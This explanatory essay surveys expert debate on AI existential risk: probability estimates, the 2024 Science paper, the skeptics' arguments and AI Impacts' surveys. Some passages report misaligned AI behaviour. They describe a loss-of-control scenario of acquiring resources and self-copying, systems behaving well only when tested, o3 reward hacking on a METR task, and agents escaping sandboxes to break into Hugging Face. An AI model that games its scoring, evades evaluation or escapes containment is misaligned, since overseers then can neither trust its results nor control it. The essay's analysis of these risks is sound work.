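| Yoshua Bengio | October 2025 | No figure; even 1% is unacceptable | Extinction, or a lesser catastrophe such as the end of democracy | Latest |
| Elon Musk | July 2026 | "Not zero" | AI destroys humanity; no end date | Latest |
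| Yann LeCun | 2026 | No figure; not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | Latest |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Latest |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | October 2026 | 50% | Catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence | Latest |
| Scott Aaronson, University of Texas | October 2026 | 5% to 50% | Any self-inflicted doom in which AI plays a causal role | Latest |

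Estimates of doom depend on which event is being estimated and what conditions are assumed. Christiano gave about 50% to humanity spoiling its future but only about 20% to an AI takeover, and a reporter could truthfully quote either number as his estimate of doom. Irving gave his 50% on the assumption that superintelligence exists, so someone who accepted his figure but saw only a 40% chance of anybody building it would put the overall risk from superintelligence at 20%.

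Bengio said he based his figure on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a somewhat higher chance that AI itself or people using it would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, which is higher than his figure. He may have thought that humanity could survive such an attack, or he may just have been rounding a guess.

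In June 2024, Hinton's own estimate of the risk was above 50%, but he usually said 10% to 20% because he knew other well-informed people who thought it was much lower, and he adjusted his figure toward theirs. That is a sensible way to form a belief, but it makes his public estimate less useful for counting expert opinions. If several experts adjust toward one another, their numbers will be similar even when their private judgements differ widely. In April 2025, he called the 10% to 20% figure "just a wild guess".

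### The Science paper and the Nobel Prize

Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues followed the warning with proposals in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which the journal Science published in May 2024. Their co-authors included Russell, Song, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died in March. They wrote that companies were moving toward systems that act on their own and pursue goals, and that safety research was falling behind. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

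"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" described a loss of control in more detail than either the pause letter or the extinction statement had. A system with undesirable goals could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, influence decision-makers and copy itself to servers around the world. Companies and armies might let it do so, because those that left decisions to AI would outcompete those that waited for human approval. In the worst case, humanity could be marginalized or go extinct.

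The paper called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Governments would decide in advance which measures to take if AI reached particular levels of ability. The rules would stay light if progress was slow and tighten automatically if it was fast, in which case officials should be ready to halt development until adequate protections existed.

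This design makes the probabilities in the table less important. People who disagree about whether AI will soon become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it has. But they would have to agree on the test. As Bostrom had warned, a dangerous system could pass by recognizing the test and behaving well during it. The authors listed reliable evaluation among the problems that researchers still had to solve.

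On 8 October 2024, Hinton and Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. Hopfield had signed the pause letter. Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, shared the chemistry prize the next day for predicting protein structures. The prizes were for scientific discoveries, not forecasts about AI, but they gave Hinton a much larger audience.

On the day his Nobel Prize in Physics was announced in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told reporters he was worried that the overall consequence might be "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control". In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December, he warned first about existing dangers, including surveillance, fraud and cyberattacks. He then warned about digital beings more intelligent than people, and said that companies driven by short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. He called for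 urgent research into how to prevent such beings from wanting to take control, a question he had posed at MIT a year earlier.

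## The experts who reject the concern and their arguments

Yann LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), and he held much the same view at the end of 2026. He expects machines to surpass people one day and trusts engineers to keep them safe. Other skeptics share his conclusion for different reasons, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that such machines are close. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender think that talk of extinction is itself harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to stay in control of it.

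In July 2024, after a year of debates with LeCun, Bengio responded to many of the skeptics' arguments in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He begins with the burden of proof. Nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human system behave as its developers intend, he argues, so anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. That demand is fair to a skeptic who wants to ignore the subject, but less fair to one who only opposes an expensive measure, because the people proposing the measure also have to justify it.

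### LeCun and safety through engineering

LeCun denies that machines would share people's evolved drive to dominate, and he has proposed a way to make them obedient. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, then picks the actions that best meet its objectives. Engineers would fix some of those objectives in advance, and the system could not alter them. They could add guardrails, such as a rule that a household robot holding a knife must keep its arm still when somebody is near. The machine's obedience would then be built into its design rather than depend on what it had learned.

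Yann LeCun expects engineers to get AI guardrails right the way they got aircraft right, by building, testing and repairing. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction"), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than making jets. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

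Bengio directly answers the guardrail proposal in his essay, although he was addressing companies in general. Suppose a system has a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, that it must not violate. If it can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a plan that satisfies both, and the search will tend to find plans that obey the letter of S but not its purpose. Companies already pay lawyers to do this with tax law. A better planner is also better at finding loopholes, so a guardrail that works for a household robot may fail for a system that can outthink the people who wrote the guardrail.

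LeCun can reply that engineers will close the loopholes as they find them. That works if failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) roughly estimates that airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or fewer than one per 10 million flights. The industry reached that record through decades of crashes that investigators were able to study. Engineers will learn from early AI failures in the same way if progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, but Yampolskiy warns that people may get no second chance if a system becomes dangerous faster than they learn to contain it.

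In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called totally preventable. He said that the agents had done exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

He may be right about that, and this was the kind of survivable failure his theory predicts. But engineers could have prevented it and didn't. In 2023 he argued that people would not build unsafe AI, and three years later he complained that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. His argument depends on real companies being careful, but calling a failure "preventable" means only that careful companies could prevent it. An agent that does what people asked in a way they never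 wanted is also close to what Wiener had in mind in 1960.

LeCun also argues that if somebody does build a dangerous system, good people will have better AI to counter it. Bengio doubts that more or better AI would be enough, because some weapons favour the attacker. A rogue system could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure. People rarely use biological weapons, partly because the disease might spread back to them, but that risk would not deter a machine.

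### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun also thinks the companies giving the loudest warnings have built on the wrong technology. He calls large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left Meta to build systems with models of the physical world at his own company, AMI Labs.

He often supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence") reproduced in November 2026. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-like pieces of text, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about 2 megabytes a second:

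Text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes from this that nobody will reach human-level AI by training only on text.

The calculation illustrates well how much of the world never gets written down, but it is weaker as a proof, because bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any of it. Developers train the leading models on images as well as text, and by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. So even if LeCun is right about text, he could be wrong about the systems companies sell.

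The existential-risk argument does not depend on language models either. If AMI Labs succeeds, it will build machines that understand their surroundings and plan ahead, abilities that Carlsmith listed among those that would make a system dangerous. LeCun's criticism of language models is a reason to expect the danger later and from a different kind of machine.

In Seoul, he said that today's AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Bengio argues that matching the best people at AI research would be enough to make a system dangerous, even if it were worse than people at other things. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and they might produce something far more capable within months. LeCun can answer that research needs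 experiments, which take time and computer chips however many researchers there are. But clumsy robots and unreliable common sense would not by themselves stop the process Bengio describes.

### Mitchell on intelligence and common sense

Mitchell attacks the idea of superintelligence itself. In a New York Times essay, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019), she criticized an example from Stuart Russell, who imagined a machine that is told to return carbon dioxide to its old level and does so by getting rid of people. She debated superintelligence with Russell on a podcast in February 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

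Mitchell objected that to carry out that plan, the machine would have to understand human beings well enough to outwit all of them, yet be too stupid to realize that they wanted a stable climate so they could go on living in it. She thinks nobody should expect to find both in one machine. She considers it a mistake to treat intelligence as a quantity that a machine can keep gaining while it lacks everything else. In people, intelligence is bound up with common sense, a body, emotions, and a life among others whose values they share.

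In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell argues that researchers came to make this mistake by assuming that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, and that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. She says they also use words such as "understand" and "learn" for programs that do something much more limited, and then come to take those words literally.

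Endorsers reply that a system can know what people meant and still not pursue it. A tax adviser knows what the legislators intended and uses that knowledge to get around it. Some evidence suggests that AI systems already behave like this on a small scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program but instead found and submitted the answer that the scoring software had already computed. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

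The result partly supports Mitchell's argument. The model did not misread the instruction, and today's chatbots are generally good at working out what people mean, so a machine destroying the world through a misunderstanding looks less plausible than it did when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. But the model cheated even though it understood the instruction. Mitchell could fairly answer that cheating on a programming test is a long way from killing everyone, and that a system trained on human writing may learn human values as well as knowledge. That may be true, but it changes the argument from one about the meaning of "intelligence" to one about what training produces.

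Bengio thinks that arguments about "true" intelligence distract from the question of risk. He cares about what a system can achieve and what it is trying to achieve. If somebody deliberately gave a system a murderous goal, as he fears, the system would be more dangerous if it understood the instruction correctly.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell argued on the same side at a sold-out public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the proposition that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The audience voted before and after:

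| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 67% | 33% |
| After | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates declares the winner by the change in the audience vote, and LeCun and Mitchell won its debate on artificial intelligence because the vote moved three points toward them (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Almost two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them at the end.

The result is less reliable than it looks. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), written by an admitted supporter of the losing side, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody has said how many people replied. Even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about four points, which is more than the swing. Munk Debates also publicised the result as showing that only 3% of the audience had changed their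 opinions. That doesn't follow, because people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. Before the debate, 92% had said that they might change their minds, but the totals barely moved.

The debate is more useful as a record of how much the two skeptics disagreed. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, though important parts were still missing. He said the risk was about the same as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark estimated at 1 in 100 million. Mitchell expected AI to stay below human ability for a long time and declined to give a number. Her forecast would make LeCun's guardrails unnecessary for now, while his would contradict her main reason for calm. A listener could vote no based on either case, but could not consistently accept both in full.

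Mitchell also told the audience that speculation about extinction distracts from what AI is already doing to people. Other critics have made this their main argument.

### Gebru, Bender and the charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 they and two colleagues published a paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. The pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper, and all four objected within days.

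In their statement, they argued that the harms of AI are real and present, and result from the acts of people and companies. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds draws attention to imaginary dangers and lets the companies responsible for the real ones escape notice. Alex Hanna and Bender later gave further examples in Scientific American, including wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Gebru and Bender also deny that language models are on the way to becoming minds, so they reject the claim about extinction as well as the attention it gets.

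Some academics writing around the same time put more weight on the evidence. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, called Hinton's warnings science fiction "dressed up as science". Others questioned whether the people who signed the extinction statement believed it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once if they thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks the danger is immediate, but most signatories were worried about machines that nobody had built yet.

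The journal Nature made this charge in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An excerpt reproduced by the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, gives two reasons. Portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, leaving out other communities.

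Nature's editorial offered little argument that the risk was not real. The economics blog Marginal Revolution complained in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editors had dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement". The philosopher Huw Price wrote a fuller reply, at first with Matthew Connolly. Their preprint, *Nature and the machines*, called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement".

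Price's principle, which gave the later version its title, is that the greater the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending one real case home is much worse. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that someone who wants the world to set aside a danger to eight billion people must likewise be far more certain than someone who wants to investigate it. Several leading scientists in the field had raised the alarm, and Nature could not have had the expertise to overrule them with that much confidence.

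Price compares the editors to the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers had warned them about its seals. The managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The comparison is too favorable to the endorsers, as Price partly admits, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, while nobody has designed a superintelligence.

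Price shows that Nature should not have dismissed the risk. He doesn't answer its claim that the warnings themselves do damage, and his own principle gives that claim some support. If talk of all-powerful machines pushes governments into an arms race, the result could also be a catastrophe, so the bar for taking that possibility seriously should be low too. People who said they were worried about AI founded OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which suggests that the fear of warnings fuelling a race is not absurd.

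Bengio replies that people in a democracy discuss many problems at once, and that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of victims of child labour. Both camps want governments to regulate AI companies, and he thinks their quarrel mainly helps people who want no regulation. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise saw no need to choose between existential risk and present harms. But the two causes can still compete for time and money. A legislator who has time for one AI bill must decide what to put in it, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both superintelligence research and wrongful arrests.

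### What the distraction experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about AI causing extinction make people care less about its present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and nobody took part in more than one.

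Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various kinds of harm, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how big its impact would be.

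The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect this large if the headlines had made no difference, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
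| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
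| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably reduce their other worries. In the first experiment, worry about immediate harms also rose. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less, though the effect narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third, larger experiment, so it may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their paper's title.

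The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that frightening headlines push other problems out of people's minds. They have less bearing on the complaints from Nature and Gebru. Participants could rate every danger highly without choosing between them, whereas ministers, journalists and research funders have limited time and money. The experiments were also too short to measure what years of such headlines might do.

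### "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet. They call it normal because they expect people to adopt it as they adopted those technologies, over decades and without losing control. Much of the essay is about the gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it changes in the world.

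Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a new technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and finally institutions reorganise themselves to get the full benefit. The last stage is usually slow. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to learn that small motors allowed them to rearrange the whole building. Where mistakes can kill, even the early stages take time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used program for spotting sepsis in hospital patients that turned out to miss two thirds of the cases.

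Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that controlling AI is a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, in which people are safe only if they can win or if the machine is on their side. They distinguish capability from power. However capable a system is, they argue, it gets access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons only when somebody grants it, and people can base that decision on how well the system has behaved when less was at stake. Engineers already know many ways to limit powerful systems, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring and auditing it, and installing circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a large part of human work.

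The most detailed published answer came from Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people can adopt chatbots without rebuilding a factory, and that doctors and programmers had started using them without waiting for their employers to draw up a policy. More importantly, they argued that slow adoption in places like hospitals would not slow down an AI company that used AI to do its own research. Such a company could get a long way towards superintelligence before the rest of the economy had adapted to the previous model. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this point, arguing that progress in research also depends on slow experiments and feedback from real use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much an AI company can learn without the outside world.

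Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control also depends on companies withholding power from a system until it has shown it can be trusted. Bengio doubts they will, because firms have often put profit before safety, and he cites fossil fuels and thalidomide as examples. A company with impatient customers will be tempted to grant permissions early. And if Bostrom's treacherous turn is possible, good behaviour in unimportant jobs is poor evidence of how a system will behave in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem for testers to work on, and regard a catastrophe from it as speculative. Bengio agrees with them that experts' probability estimates are not enough to guide policy, but thinks people can still reason about what a superintelligent system with bad goals would do.

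In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in ways that narrow the disagreement. They stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. They also acknowledged that AI differs from electricity in that a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, though they still expected those people to change their habits slowly.

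Two months later they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They did not expect this to happen soon, but their reassurance depends on that forecast. A person who thinks strong AGI is three years away can accept much of their essay and still be alarmed.

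### How the predictions have fared

Several skeptics made claims about what AI could not do, and recent systems have proved some of those claims wrong. In a 2022 podcast, LeCun said that a model trained on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. A commenter on Von Wendt's account recalled that LeCun also predicted at the Munk Debate that large language models would soon be obsolete, but the leading companies still build on them more than three years later.

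Reasoning is another example. In May 2026, LeCun called AI tools powerful but still not very good at reasoning, according to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy* ("It won't destroy the world or the job market"). That was already hard to defend in mathematics, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and by October LeCun was making his exception for mathematics and software. Mitchell's forecast that AI would stay below human ability for a long time has failed in those fields too. Other researchers also underestimated AI. Bengio wrote in 2024 that dialogue systems did not reason and plan as well as people, and most researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to take decades.

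LeCun and Mitchell's predictions about the physical world have held up better. On 20 November 2026, a researcher at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, together with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared two days later that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said it could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, and that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

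NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who replied that driverless taxis were already carrying customers, and that the 17-year-old had been learning about the world for 17 years. Still, LeCun was right that nobody had a car that could drive itself everywhere. If the proof survives checking, Musk and LeCun will both have had a point, because a machine could be far better than people at mathematics and worse at kitchen tasks. Mitchell had warned researchers to expect this unevenness when she criticized the assumption that tasks easy for people are also easy for machines.

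The evidence on slow diffusion is mixed. People took up chatbots faster than almost any earlier product, but a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found practically no effect on pay or working hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, though the study covers chatbots and not the agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Bengio cites a Swiss experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than ordinary people. This is some evidence against their prediction, but not a direct test, because the experiment did not use trained persuaders or ask anyone to do something harmful to themselves.

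LeCun thinks a superhuman machine would have no wish to dominate, and Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary safeguards would contain one. These claims matter most to the outcome, but no existing system can test them because they concern machines more capable than any that people have had to control. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can escape a badly built sandbox, but not whether a well-built one would contain something much more intelligent.

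## How many experts are worried: surveys from 2016 to 2026

Hinton, LeCun and the other well-known endorsers and skeptics are not a representative sample, so counting them can't show how common each view is among people who work on AI. That requires defining a group in advance and asking everyone in it the same questions. Etzioni did this with the AAAI's fellows in 2016, but he asked only when superintelligence would arrive. In the same year AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began asking researchers who had published machine-learning papers how good or bad the result would be.

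### Who answered

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find.

| Survey | Invited | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 1,600 | 21% | 352 |
| 2022 | About 4,300 | 17% | 738 |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 |
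| December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 |

The fourth survey drew 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. It published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the respondents had answered long before the break-in at Hugging Face. The sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from.

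### What the surveys asked

Since it began, the survey has included a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume such machines exist and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median (middle) answers for 2016 as 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

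Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked directly about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question comes in three versions, and each respondent gets one of them at random:

- The general wording gives the cause as "future AI advances" and sets no time limit.
- The control wording gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
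- The 100-year wording, added in 2023, is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey, lists the medians:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| General wording | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Control wording | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| 100-year wording | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

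The mean answers to the three direct questions in 2023 were much higher, at 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%. In December 2024, the median answer to the general wording was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings that year, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median answer was twice as high for extinction through loss of control as for extinction by AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more probable. Different people answered each question, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the middle of opinion might simply lie near the divide between 5% and 10%, in which case chance differences between the groups could explain the gap. But the gap appeared again in 2023 with much larger groups, so chance is a less likely explanation. People may find a disaster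 more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

### How the same answers produce different headlines

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

An invented example with almost the same statistics shows how this can happen. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The two middle answers are both 5%, so that is the median, while the mean is 16.2%. Four of the ten answer 10% or more, and seven answer 5% or more.

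The two most worried people in this group account for about three quarters of the mean, but the median would stay the same even if both raised their answers to 100%. The median describes a typical respondent but doesn't show how worried some of the others are. The mean includes everyone's answer but is close to hardly any of them. The share of people who meet a threshold, such as "10% or more", treats an answer of 10% the same as one of 80%.

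Journalists have presented these figures differently. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made the median sound like a figure researchers had agreed on. It also left out disempowerment, which people might survive. IFLScience called the 5% median a mean. In Time, Pillay (2024) reported that a majority gave at least 5%, which sounds more like a count of worried people. A journalist using the mean could have reported that researchers put the odds at about one in six.

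Rounding also makes the median jump. Most people answer in round numbers, and few choose a number between 5% and 10%. If the share answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%, the median can double from 5% to 10% even though hardly anyone has changed their mind. Something like this probably happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median for the general wording doubled but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents were somewhat more worried than in 2023, but not twice as worried, either because researchers' views had changed or because more worried researchers had replied.

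### Mitchell's objection to "half of AI researchers"

The best-known version of the threshold figure comes from the 2022 survey. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that AI Impacts had surveyed over 700 researchers and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Melanie Mitchell examined the claim the next month in a post on her Substack, *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?*

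She pointed out that the 10% median came from the control wording, which only about 160 of the 738 respondents had answered. The claim therefore rested on about 80 of the more than 4,000 people AI Impacts had invited.

Mitchell was right that the essay had overstated its evidence. The main problem was that it quoted the wording with the highest median, when the general wording in the same survey had a median of 5%. The small number of answers mattered less, because AI Impacts had assigned the wordings at random. With 160 answers, the share of all respondents who would have given 10% or more is known to within about eight percentage points.

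By December 2024, about half of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more for each of the three wordings, so "half of the researchers who answered" had become a fair summary. The figure may not hold for AI researchers as a whole, because those who did not answer may hold different views.

### The people who did not answer

In the 2024 survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 people, gave a probability of at least 10%. If everyone who did not reply would have given less than 10%, the true share among the people invited would be about 4%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it would be about 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey result depends on the assumption that the 90% who did not reply are fairly similar to those who did.

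Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered form of the general question. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to come.

AI Impacts tries to avoid attracting mainly people who already worry about AI risk. It writes to each author separately, pays respondents ($50 in 2023) and describes the subject vaguely. The 2023 invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that even if those who didn't finish were the least worried of all, the 2023 median would still be 5%.

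She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which nearly all safety researchers would say. She found the same median of 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little".

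This last check is good evidence that committed endorsers did not produce the headline figure, though it doesn't rule out subtler selection. Among researchers who have barely considered the question, those who find it interesting may still be more willing to take a 15-minute survey about the future. The check also shows that people who have hardly thought about the danger give the same answer, which is a poor reason to treat the answer as expert judgement.

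AI Impacts also looked up public details of many people who had not replied in 2023 and compared them with respondents. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, and those who did reply expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so correcting for this would make the results slightly less extreme. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for this would raise the estimated risk. Neither difference is large enough to change the overall result, but data on gender and education can't show whether people chose not to reply because of their opinions.

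The response rate is ordinary. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and about 10% was expected for invitation lists as long as hers. The rate is therefore not a sign of unusual carelessness, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased, and Grace's rate has fallen with each new survey.

### What an answer of 5% is worth

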